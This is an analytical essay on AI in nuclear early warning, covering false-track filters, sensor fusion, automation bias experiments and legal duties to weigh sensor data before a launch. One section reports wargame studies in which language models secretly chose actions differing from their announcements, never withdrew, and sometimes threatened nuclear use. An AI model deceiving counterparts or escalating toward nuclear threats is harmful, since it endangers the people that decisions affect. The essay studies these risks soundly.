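Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are currently "taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Five months later, participants in a Washington meeting on AI and nuclear risk said that AI was already part of some of these systems, though they may have been using a broader definition. Shanahan still expected AI to affect nuclear decisions indirectly, because intelligence and conventional military systems feed information into the nuclear ones.

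The project closest to deployment is a filter for false missile tracks. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, according to Space Systems Command, which develops the service's equipment. There are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies five or six real launches a month, presumably tests and missiles fired in regional wars.

The defence company Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software that cuts false tracks from some of the infrared satellites by 80%, as Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. The company planned for crews to start using it in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did, since Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes the software's benefits as a possibility.

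If the filter removed 80% of false tracks and no real launches, 240 false tracks would remain for each real one. That would save the crews a lot of work, but a track that got through would still have only about a 0.4% chance of being a real missile. A filter that wrongly discarded one real launch in 1,000 would lose about one every 15 years. Random errors would not hide a mass attack, because the filter would still pass nearly all the missiles. It would be much more dangerous if the filter consistently misclassified a new type of missile.

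Software that fuses data from many sensors is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system to combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the system must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must also produce "confidence-scored alerts" for arrangements ranging from an analyst in the loop to full automation.

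This request covers space and missile threats in general, not only nuclear warning. US commanders also want AI to help run Golden Dome, the country's planned missile defence system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

Using AI to spot faulty warning sensors or brief a president still seems to be only a proposal. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, describes how a briefing tool might develop. It could begin as a digital copy of the Black Book, the binder of reference material a US president would use in a nuclear decision. Later versions might search other databases, predict what the president wanted to know, and finally recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step would probably be riskier than the one before.

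### The case for using AI

Long argues that early warning suits AI because it requires assessing many different inputs quickly, and there are extensive records of past launches to compare them with. The present system's processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. Long therefore considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing risk.

AI might also have caught some of the past equipment faults. Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual patterns that indicate a broken sensor or unreliable data. In June 1980, software monitoring all the displays could probably have flagged within seconds that the command posts were receiving different numbers. The command post crews took minutes to notice, and by then the bomber crews had started their engines.

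However, ordinary software could have done the same job, and NORAD's repairs after the June alarms needed no machine learning. AI would be more useful for faults that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

In a less encouraging example, Lin writes that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have classed the false attack of November 1979 as real, because a realistic simulation supplies all the readings that a real attack would. That depends on what data the AI received. An AI that used only NORAD's processed data would probably have made this mistake. One that also received the direct sensor data, which showed no attack, might have detected the conflict, as the officers did.

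Long also suggests that AI could quickly combine the sensor data with intelligence about an enemy's readiness or submarine patrols. This could help, but a president might then count the same crisis twice, first as part of the AI's score and again when judging that score. The display would therefore need to show what the sensors alone indicated.

### Does faster detection give leaders more time?

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time to decide. Their argument has six steps:

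1. A missile usually arrives in less than 30 minutes, so extra time to think is very valuable.
2. AI processes sensor data quickly, so it seems to offer that time.
3. Tests can show how often a program is right, but not whether it is right about the warning in front of the crew. Since one false report could lead to nuclear war, people must check it.
4. Machine-learning programs sometimes make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Researchers have found many by designing inputs to fool them, and nobody can rule out similar mistakes in early warning.
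5. To judge whether an output is true, people may need to understand the reasons for it. The program's workings are opaque, so this takes longer.
6. Checking may therefore use up the time that the AI saved, or even more.

In Blair's timetable, satellites detect a launch at minute one and crews report their confidence at minute four, so faster interpretation by AI could save at most three minutes at that stage. It would not bring a missile into a radar's view or get officials to the telephone any sooner. A check that added more than three minutes would leave the president with less time to decide than without AI.

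But crews already have to check the warnings they get from existing computers, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it. Because the third step applies to any imperfect warning system, the argument depends mainly on the fourth and fifth steps, which give reasons to think AI would need more checking than the present software. If AI reduced the number of doubtful readings, crews might have more time to examine each one.

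The argument is much weaker against an AI that can only cast doubt on a warning. Such a program could flag a track as possible space debris or a sensor as possibly faulty, but could never report an attack. Its mistakes could not start a false alarm, though they could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack.

Even this program could make people more confident in a false alarm, because they would notice when it did not flag an alarm as false. Suppose it flags 90% of false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of real attacks. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of an attack after a single alarm was 58%. A flag would lower this to about 7%, but the absence of a flag would raise it to about 93%. Crews would therefore need to know how often the program missed false alarms, especially unfamiliar kinds.

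Keeping the original data visible also lets officers question an AI's report without understanding the program. For example, an officer can question a report of 200 missiles if the satellite display is empty. In November 1979, officers with direct data noticed anomalies within a minute. A check that quick could preserve most of the time saved by using AI.

If an AI found a pattern that people could not see, an officer could look at the same readings and still not know whether the pattern was real. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for software that finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The argument of Amoroso and colleagues is strongest for this kind of software, because it offers the most help and people are least able to check it.

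AI might also save time without giving the president longer to decide. Israeli sources said that an AI system called Gospel raised the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt pressure to approve them as fast as the system produced them. Similarly, a commander who receives an assessment two minutes earlier may expect an answer two minutes earlier. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness could be useful because it leaves time for diplomacy.

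### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack because no country has launched one. Sensors have recorded many missile tests and conventional missiles fired in wars. American sensors record about 65 real launches a year, based on Space Systems Command's figures.

These recordings are good for learning to detect a missile but much less useful for learning to judge whether it is a threat. A test launch and the first missile of an attack might look the same in satellite data for the first minute. Long's point about extensive historical data is therefore right about detection, but it does not settle whether AI can learn the harder task of recognizing a threat.

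Developers could train the program on simulated attacks to make up for the lack of real ones, but it would then learn what they thought an attack would look like. If they always simulated hundreds of missiles, it might rate a real attack with five missiles as unlikely, just as Petrov doubted a warning of five. If simulation data entered the live warning system by mistake, as happened in November 1979, the program might also rate it as very likely to be a real attack, because it would closely match the training examples.

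The lack of real attacks also makes such a program hard to test. Nobody can measure what share of real attacks it would miss. False alarms are easier to count, but serious ones are rare. If a system runs for *T* years without a false warning of a mass attack, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. Showing with that confidence that such warnings occur less than once a century would take about 300 years without one. Developers could test the program faster by replaying old recordings, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

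### One picture from many sensors

A display that fuses satellite and radar reports into a single figure, such as "attack, 99%", can make a weak warning look strong. An officer who sees only that figure cannot tell whether it comes from two independent sensors or from one error counted twice. Seeing the reports separately would let the officer ask whether they might have a common cause.

Fusion software can also make this error. In the earlier example of two sensors whose alarms had a common cause, a program that wrongly treated the alarms as independent would put the peacetime chance of an attack at 27% instead of 3%.

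Careful programmers could allow for the common causes they knew about, but fusion adds a new one because every reading passes through the same software. Shanahan warns that an error in one AI model could spread to others that use its output. For instance, if one program misidentifies a rocket and a second uses that result to estimate the enemy's intentions, their agreement adds very little evidence. A leader who does not know that the second program relied on the first may take their agreement as confirmation.

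### How readily people accept a machine's advice

People can catch these errors only if they are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false warning, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

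Amoroso and colleagues describe how the risk of blame might lead an officer to defer to AI. Someone who overrides the system and is wrong will probably be blamed personally, while someone who follows it can blame the machine. In missile warning, this could discourage a junior officer from rejecting an AI report of an attack.

In a 2022 experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice from AI when deciding whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are especially overconfident.

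*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The researchers invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part.

Participants identified each aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

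| Result | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

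The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad AI advice. They also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, which is desirable in a warning crew. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain these differences, but their study design cannot establish the cause.

The public's low practice score may also explain the difference between the groups. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and it is reasonable for people who cannot do a task to take advice about it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

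The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, in both groups. This figure seems too high. Only about half the advice was right, so 45% would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The measure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

These rates should not be applied directly to missile warning. The cadets were looking at pictures and had no reason to fear an attack. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a real warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A very accurate AI might therefore leave its crew less prepared to notice the few mistakes it makes.

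### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some 2026 studies had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

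The models never chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines had a large effect on results. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, including 76 about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons in less than 2% of answers.

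The models' answers also varied between attempts. They gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others. On average, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries might be strategically sensible.

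These results are a good reason not to let a language model recommend a strike, but they do not measure how well AI interprets sensor data. The models received written descriptions of a crisis, not infrared signals or radar tracks. The scenarios in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark have no correct answers, so they cannot test whether a model can tell a true missile report from a false one. The benchmark's answer options also did not include asking for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning.

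A test of sensor interpretation would give an AI data from real launches and harmless objects, along with corrupted data, and count both missed launches and false alarms. The AI tested might be a specialised classifier that has little in common with a chatbot. The language-model studies are more relevant to briefing tools, because a model that gives different advice each time could affect which options a president considers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the exact rates in those studies may no longer hold.

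### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all these problems.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Can find faults before a crisis | Goes out of date when the software changes |
| Separate channel for raw data | Lets crews compare the AI's report with the readings | Does not help if the sensors themselves are misleading |
| Displayed uncertainty | Shows crews when a warning is weak | The stated confidence may itself be wrong |
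| Letting AI only raise doubts | Stops AI from starting a false alarm | AI may cast doubt on a real attack |

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review every few years would not be enough for software that changes every few months, so reviewers would also need to examine each important update.

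The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the crew and the AI together, including with false alarms and deliberate attempts to deceive the system. It also recommends requiring new tests and approval before anyone moves a tool into a riskier role. Without such a rule, a filter that helps crews sort tracks might gradually become the main basis for declaring an attack.

A displayed confidence score of 95% should mean that about 95 in 100 such alerts are real, but nobody can check this for nuclear attacks. It would be more useful to show which sensors contributed, whether they share any equipment, and how far the readings differ from anything in the program's training data. Crews would also need training to use this information, and the cadets' results give some hope that such training could work.

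Shanahan proposes that leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, though a president would learn only which assessments to question. Amoroso and colleagues want to put human-centred design, clear responsibility and training against automation bias into a treaty or, failing that, into national military rules. Lin thinks an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be impossible to verify, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without examining the code it is running. Each country could still limit AI in its own systems, since it would benefit from fewer false alarms whatever its rivals did.

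The separate channel for raw data is probably the most valuable of these safeguards. Officers used direct sensor data to recognize that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, and a similar channel could expose some AI errors without anyone having to understand the software. It would have helped Petrov much less, because the satellite's own reading was misleading.

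## Whether a launch decision must weigh the available sensor information

A separate channel for raw sensor data helps only if decision-makers pay attention to it. No US statute specifies how a president must decide on a launch. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill (2021) calls for Congress to establish a process, partly out of concern that a president might bypass advisers, ignore relevant facts and law, and order a strike too hastily.

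Even without a statute, a leader might have a moral duty, or a duty under international law, to weigh what the satellites and radars report. People can mean four different things by this:

| Claim | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| A leader must consider the available sensor information | Launching without looking at it or hearing about it |
| A leader must follow it | Waiting when the sensors report an attack |
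| A leader may not retaliate without it | Retaliating for an attack that no satellite or radar detected |
| A leader may launch on it alone | Nothing, because it is a permission |

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a president who studies the displays, concludes that they are wrong and decides not to launch has considered the sensor information without following it.

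A duty to follow the sensors is the easiest to reject. In 1983 it would have required Petrov to treat sunlight on clouds as five missiles. It also doesn't specify what to do when a satellite indicates an attack and a working radar shows nothing. And a sensor can at best show that missiles are coming, not how to respond, so a president can fully believe a warning and still decide to wait.

The ban on retaliating without sensor information is too strict. Sensors might miss a nuclear bomb smuggled into a harbour on a ship, or an attack might destroy the radars before they transmitted any data. A leader who has spoken to people who saw the explosion has better evidence of an attack than a satellite usually provides. A leader still needs adequate evidence, whatever its source, that an attack has happened and of who carried it out.

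People have argued about launching on sensor information alone since before the United States had warning satellites. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning*, American officials were already discussing whether it was proper and moral in 1960, because a false warning could start a war that nobody intended. Permission to launch on sensor information alone is ambiguous, because it could refer to the evidence of an attack or to the whole basis for responding. Sensors may sometimes provide all the evidence that missiles are in the air, but they can't show whether somebody launched them on purpose, or whether firing back now would achieve anything that firing back tomorrow would not. A leader therefore has to rely on other judgements too. Whether a country should make it a policy to wait until an explosion confirms the attack is a separate question.

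That leaves the duty to consider sensor information, which is the most modest of the four claims and has the best argument behind it.

### The argument for a duty to consider

The argument has three premises:

1. Using force in defence requires adequate grounds for believing that an attack is occurring.
2. In the few minutes available, sensors supply most of those grounds.
3. A decision-maker may not ignore available grounds.

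If all three are true, a leader who wants to launch in those minutes has to consider the sensor information first.

Philosophers disagree about why defensive force needs grounds, and a few deny that it does. On a purely objective view, only the facts matter, so a president who launched on a coin toss would be justified if missiles happened to be on their way. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, replies that such a theory cannot guide anybody, since people have to act on what they have reason to believe. Steinhoff requires a justified *true* belief that the conditions for using force are met, which is more than the first premise needs. By that standard, a launch during a false alarm is unjustified however good the evidence was, because the belief was false. Someone who thinks reasonable belief is enough would disagree about that launch, but would still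 agree that a leader with no grounds may not launch.

Even on the objective view, a leader has a practical reason to check the sensor information. If only a real attack could justify the launch, a leader who cares about being justified will want to know whether the attack is real.

The second premise is true of some warnings but doubtful for others. In a surprise attack, hardly anything but the sensors could reveal the missiles before they landed. After weeks of crisis, a leader would also have intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and perhaps a call from the other country's leader. Hayes notes that under STRATCOM's warning instruction, warning that an enemy may soon start hostilities is expected to come more from intelligence sources than from sensors. In the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm, the most useful evidence was a letter that never reached the radar crew.

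The argument requires only that sensors supply some, not most, of the important grounds for a launch decision, and that nothing else could replace those grounds in time. Even if intelligence suggested that an attack was likely this week, only the satellites and radars could show whether it had begun in the last ten minutes.

The third premise needs more revision. A president with seven minutes cannot inspect every display in Colorado, and it would be unreasonable to require it. "Available" has to mean that the information could reach the decision-maker in time to be useful, and "ignore" has to mean neglecting something that could change the decision.

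With those qualifications the premise is hard to satisfy, because a reading can matter a great deal even to someone nearly certain. Suppose a president is 99.5% sure that an attack is under way and needs to be 99% sure to launch. A radar reading is due in one minute, before the deadline. The radars detect 99% of real attacks and show nothing in 99% of false alarms.

Of 1,000 warnings as convincing as this one, about 995 would be real and five false. The radars would show nothing in about ten of the real attacks and in nearly all of the five false alarms. A president who sees an empty radar display should therefore lower the probability of an attack from 99.5% to about 67%, and hold back. Waiting a minute for the radar data would prevent almost all of the five mistaken launches, but would also mean holding back in about ten real attacks. A launch threshold of 99% implies that a mistaken launch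 is 99 times as bad as a timely one is good, so the benefit of waiting far outweighs the harm. The president therefore has a strong reason to check the radars even though 99.5% is already above the threshold.

The repaired premise also shows who is exempt. Consider the president who decided long ago never to launch before a nuclear explosion. No reading could make that president launch, so ignoring the sensors does not make the decision to wait any worse. The duty applies to leaders who might launch. (Even the president who will certainly wait should want somebody to watch the screens, because people need to take shelter and bombers need to leave their bases.)

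### When the information is known to be corrupted

Requiring a leader to consider information that everybody knows is false may seem perverse. Courts exclude some kinds of tainted evidence altogether, and a president has less time than a jury to weigh the evidence.

However, someone has to examine a report, or the equipment that produced it, to find out that it is corrupted. Giving the report no weight afterwards is one possible result of weighing it, and the right one if the report is equally likely with or without an attack.

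American warning systems already discard duplicate sensor reports. Hayes describes how each report travels by a fast route and also by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. A processor deletes the second copy so that nobody counts the same report twice. The rules for theatre warning tell staff at the missile warning centre to use all available information to establish what happened, and to identify any information they know to be false. They are supposed to label it as false rather than quietly remove it, because removing it would leave people who had already heard it believing it.

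This reply could make the duty too easy to satisfy, because a president could refuse to look at anything and claim to have given every report a weight of zero. To count as weighing, the decision to disregard a report must depend on something about the report, for example that technicians found test data in the computer that produced it. A general distrust of computers is a much worse reason, because it would apply equally to a true warning.

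Officers can examine the readings on the president's behalf and pass on the result, provided they say what they left out and why. If they leave out a reading from a faulty display without saying so, the president may hear about it from somebody else and mistake it for a second, independent warning.

### When a false picture is too vivid to discount

A better objection is that people cannot always disregard what they have seen. A president who watches 2,000 missiles cross a map and is then told the map is wrong may remain more frightened than one who never saw it. If so, considering corrupted information could make the decision worse, even for someone who tries to give it no weight.

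Some psychology supports this. Amoroso and colleagues discuss *anchoring*, in which people's later judgements stay too close to the first figure or suggestion they met. They also discuss what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the tendency to build the best story from the information at hand and neglect whatever is missing. Amoroso and colleagues apply these ideas to officers reviewing lists of bombing targets. Nobody seems to have tested the ideas on leaders who know that a missile display is false, so the size of the effect in that situation is a guess.

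The objection is a good reason to control what the president sees, but not to leave the information unexamined. An officer could study the false display and tell the president, "One computer is showing simulated missiles. The satellites and radars are working and have detected nothing." This summary contains everything useful in the display and is much less frightening.

Withholding a display gives the officer who filters it power over the launch decision. If that officer wrongly dismisses a true warning, the president might never learn of it. It would be safer if two people had to agree before withholding a display, and if the briefing mentioned that they had withheld one.

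Kahneman's point also applies to missing evidence. When an alarming satellite picture fills the screen, nothing on it shows that the radar report has yet to arrive. A briefing could make this gap visible by listing "radar: no reading expected for four minutes" beside the satellite data. This is probably more useful than hiding any of the data, because most warnings that reach a president will have no known fault.

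### Decisions made without sensors

Leaders can also decide to use nuclear weapons when no sensor has reported an attack. Rudesill summarises three situations that General Robert Kehler described to the Senate in 2017: an attack is under way or about to begin, a president considers a nuclear strike with no apparent threat, or there are signs that an enemy may be actively considering an attack. Missile sensors might provide no relevant information in the second and third.

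The argument for considering sensor information does not cover a leader who openly wants to use nuclear weapons first, for instance to avoid losing a conventional war, because its first premise is about responding to an attack. Such a leader needs a different justification and, by the same reasoning, would have to consider any evidence relevant to it.

The distinction is less clear when a leader strikes first because an attack seems imminent. In *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a chapter of their book on the law of nuclear weapons, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) imagine a country that has threatened its neighbour with a nuclear attack. The neighbour then detects warheads leaving long-term storage for a missile base. In their view, it may strike the warheads on the road if this is its last chance to defend itself and it reasonably concludes from the available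 information that the other country firmly intends to attack. A satellite photograph of the convoy would be important evidence, but not enough on its own, because countries also move warheads for exercises or maintenance.

Rudesill's proposed statute would permit nuclear use if an attack had begun or was imminent. Otherwise, officials would first have to use the available time to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options and find that non-nuclear weapons would not be enough. Like the 2017 bill on first use, the statute would do little in a convincing false alarm unless officials also had to verify the warning.

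### The letters of last resort

One exception is Britain, where a new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic missile submarines. The commander opens it only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government and killed everyone who could give orders. The prime minister's instructions might be to retaliate, to hold fire, or to use the commander's own judgement. The letters are secret, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

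The prime minister therefore makes a decision about retaliation without any sensor information. When the prime minister writes the instructions, the attack is hypothetical and may be years away or never come.

A natural reply is that the letter is a conditional order, and the commander must check whether the condition is met. Before opening the safe, the commander has to establish that the government is gone. According to a widely repeated account, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The commander is therefore collecting evidence, though from radio receivers instead of satellites and warning radars, and has much more time to do so than an American president would have.

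This reply is sound but limited, and it puts a heavy burden on the commander. Radio silence can have innocent explanations. For example, a single fault in the submarine's own equipment could make several stations seem silent at once. The commander may also be unable to find out who carried out the attack, and a letter that said only "retaliate" would not identify the attacker.

The letters also disrupt the usual division of legal responsibilities. Another chapter by Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, explains that submarine commanders normally rely on their superiors to have considered the law and all the relevant information reasonably available. That makes sense for a commander who knows only a set of coordinates. But the prime minister who wrote the letter had no information about this attack, so the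 commander cannot rely on the prime minister to have considered it.

According to the same chapter, this reliance is not justified if the supreme leader is known to be unstable, irrational or reckless. A commander who receives a launch order must then check that it is lawful, and should refuse to carry it out if they cannot check. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg recognise that this would put the officer in a very difficult position and probably breach military discipline. By similar reasoning, a commander with a letter of last resort should investigate before obeying it, since the prime minister could not have done so. The letters are consistent with the duty to consider available information only if commanders are allowed and equipped to investigate.

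### A rule that doubtful data may only stop a launch

In most of the hard cases, somebody suspects that information is corrupted but cannot prove it. One proposal is that such information may stop a launch but may never justify one. Suppose a satellite reports an attack and a radar shows nothing, and both are suspected of being faulty. Under this rule, the satellite report does not count in favour of launching, but the empty radar display is enough to delay the launch.

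According to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's chapter *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, an attack cannot go ahead if the reasonably available information leaves it unclear whether the target is lawful. Devitt (2021) describes, in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an armed drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it lost contact and had only the camera, it might have to abandon the mission.

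Bayes' rule has no such asymmetry. A doubtful report should move the probability of an attack a little in whichever direction it points. A high launch threshold already produces much of the asymmetry's effect, because weak evidence can easily pull a probability below 99% but can rarely push one above it. The asymmetric rule adds to this effect when several doubtful reports add up.

Suppose a leader thinks an attack is 10% likely. Three doubtful sensors then report an attack, and each report is ten times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. If the sensors err independently, the probability rises to 99.1%, just over a 99% threshold. If a single fault could have produced all three reports, so that together they count as only one, it rises to about 53%. The leader may have no way to tell which calculation is right. The asymmetric rule forbids the launch in both cases. This is a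 sensible precaution against counting one fault three times, but it discards good evidence if the sensors were independent.

The rule does harm mainly when the attack is real, because it may stop a timely launch. In an invented example, 1,000 warnings would lead to a launch without the rule, of which 990 are real and ten are false. The rule stops eight of the ten mistaken launches but also 30% of the timely ones, or 297. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a timely one is good, preventing the eight is worth 792 timely launches, so the rule is still well worth having. It would do more harm than good if a mistaken launch were less than about 37 times as bad. Someone who expected the rule to stop most timely launches, or few mistaken ones, could reasonably reject it.

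Holding back still allows retaliation, since submarines can respond later. Much more would be lost if doubtful data also stopped people from taking shelter or bomber crews from taking off, so the rule of holding back should apply only to launching.

If any doubt about the sensor data were enough to stop a launch, an enemy could corrupt one radar, let the Americans discover the corruption, and then fire at the silos. False data can hold back an attack as well as provoke one. In one of Devitt's examples, an adversary secretly takes over a tank crew's data feed and reports civilians in front of a building that the crew is about to attack.

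The best protection is to define in advance what counts as doubt. Every sensor is fallible, so if any possibility of error counted, the rule would forbid launching on warning altogether. That may be the right policy, but a country should adopt it openly, not through a rule about data quality. A narrower rule would require a specific reason for doubt, such as a failed self-test, a conflict with a working sensor or signs of an intruder, and would state what evidence would settle the doubt. A skilled deceiver might still exploit this rule by creating such a reason, but a leader facing an enemy that capable should not have much confidence in the alarming data either.

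### The duty to verify a target

Two branches of international law are relevant. One governs when a country may use force, and the other governs how it may fight once it does. Both require decision-makers to use the information they have, but for different purposes.

The best-known duty to verify comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" meant what was practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

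According to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, decision-makers must obtain apparently relevant information, but only where practicable. They must assess how reliable it is and consider it together with the other information they have. A senior commander who learns that a target may no longer be lawful must tell the original decision-maker in time. These duties are close to the repaired third premise of the argument, with "practicable" in place of "available".

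Lawyers dispute whether these duties cover nuclear weapons:

- Some think that only the general duty of constant care applies.
- Others think that most of the Protocol's detailed precautions apply too.
- Several NATO countries declared on ratifying the Protocol that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. They could argue that the detailed precautions are new rules of this kind.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg take a middle position. They argue that the duty of constant care binds every country, and that the detailed precautions, including verifying the target, apply wherever a country could not take constant care without them.

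The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) contains ten documents in which the command's lawyers explain their position. They hold that the Protocol as a treaty does not apply to nuclear weapons, but they accept its core protections for civilians as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. They also expect planners to rely on intelligence instead of speculation. For example, before a strike on a factory that supports the war only by paying taxes, they would want to know who owns it, what links it has to military operations and how many civilians the strike might harm.

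The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the argument about the treaty suggests. Even the strictest version of the duty would do little about false alarms, because it requires verifying the target rather than the reported attack. A Russian missile silo is a military target whether or not Russia has attacked, so a president could confirm its location, purpose and surroundings and still destroy it because a faulty computer chip had caused a false alarm.

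Another requirement may come closer to obliging decision-makers to weigh the sensor information. An attacker must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, and Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think a nuclear attack would in practice need something close to certainty about the advantage. That certainty is hard to reach on a doubtful warning, because if the attack is real, some of the silos on the target list may already be empty.

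### The duty to verify an attack

A duty to check whether an attack is happening has to come mainly from the law on self-defence. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between countries but preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

According to *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a country judges necessity for itself and must do so reasonably, on the information reasonably available to it. Nobody should later judge the decision on facts the country could not have known. This standard strongly supports a duty to consider sensor information, because a leader who refused to ask about the radars could hardly claim to have acted reasonably on the available information.

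The chapter also bears on whether a leader may launch on sensor information alone. It treats an armed attack as under way once the attacker has fired the missile, so the law does not require a country to wait for the explosion. Even so, a true report of a missile would not settle whether retaliation was lawful. If the launch was plainly an accident, force in self-defence is unlikely to be necessary. Self-defence also permits only the force needed to repel the attack or prevent further ones. Firing back does not stop warheads in flight, so a leader would have to show that it would prevent something else, such as a second wave, and no satellite can detect whether it would.

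In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. Amoroso and colleagues call extreme self-defence the only exception to the general finding, which is slightly too definite because the Court left that question open. STRATCOM's lawyers emphasise that the Court imposed no complete ban and that any nuclear use must still follow the law of armed conflict.

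A false warning of a mass attack looks like a threat to a state's survival, and the Court did not say in its opinion whether the appearance of such a threat would be enough.

### Whether an honest mistake is an excuse

Suppose a president launches nuclear weapons, sincerely believing that the country is under attack when it is not. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) sets out three rules that might apply to such a mistake under international law. The table applies them to two presidents.

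| Rule | Country whose president checked everything available | Country whose president never asked about the radars |
|---|---|---|
| Any honest mistake is an excuse | Excused | Excused |
| Only an honest and reasonable mistake is an excuse | Excused | Not excused |
| No mistake is an excuse | Not excused | Not excused |

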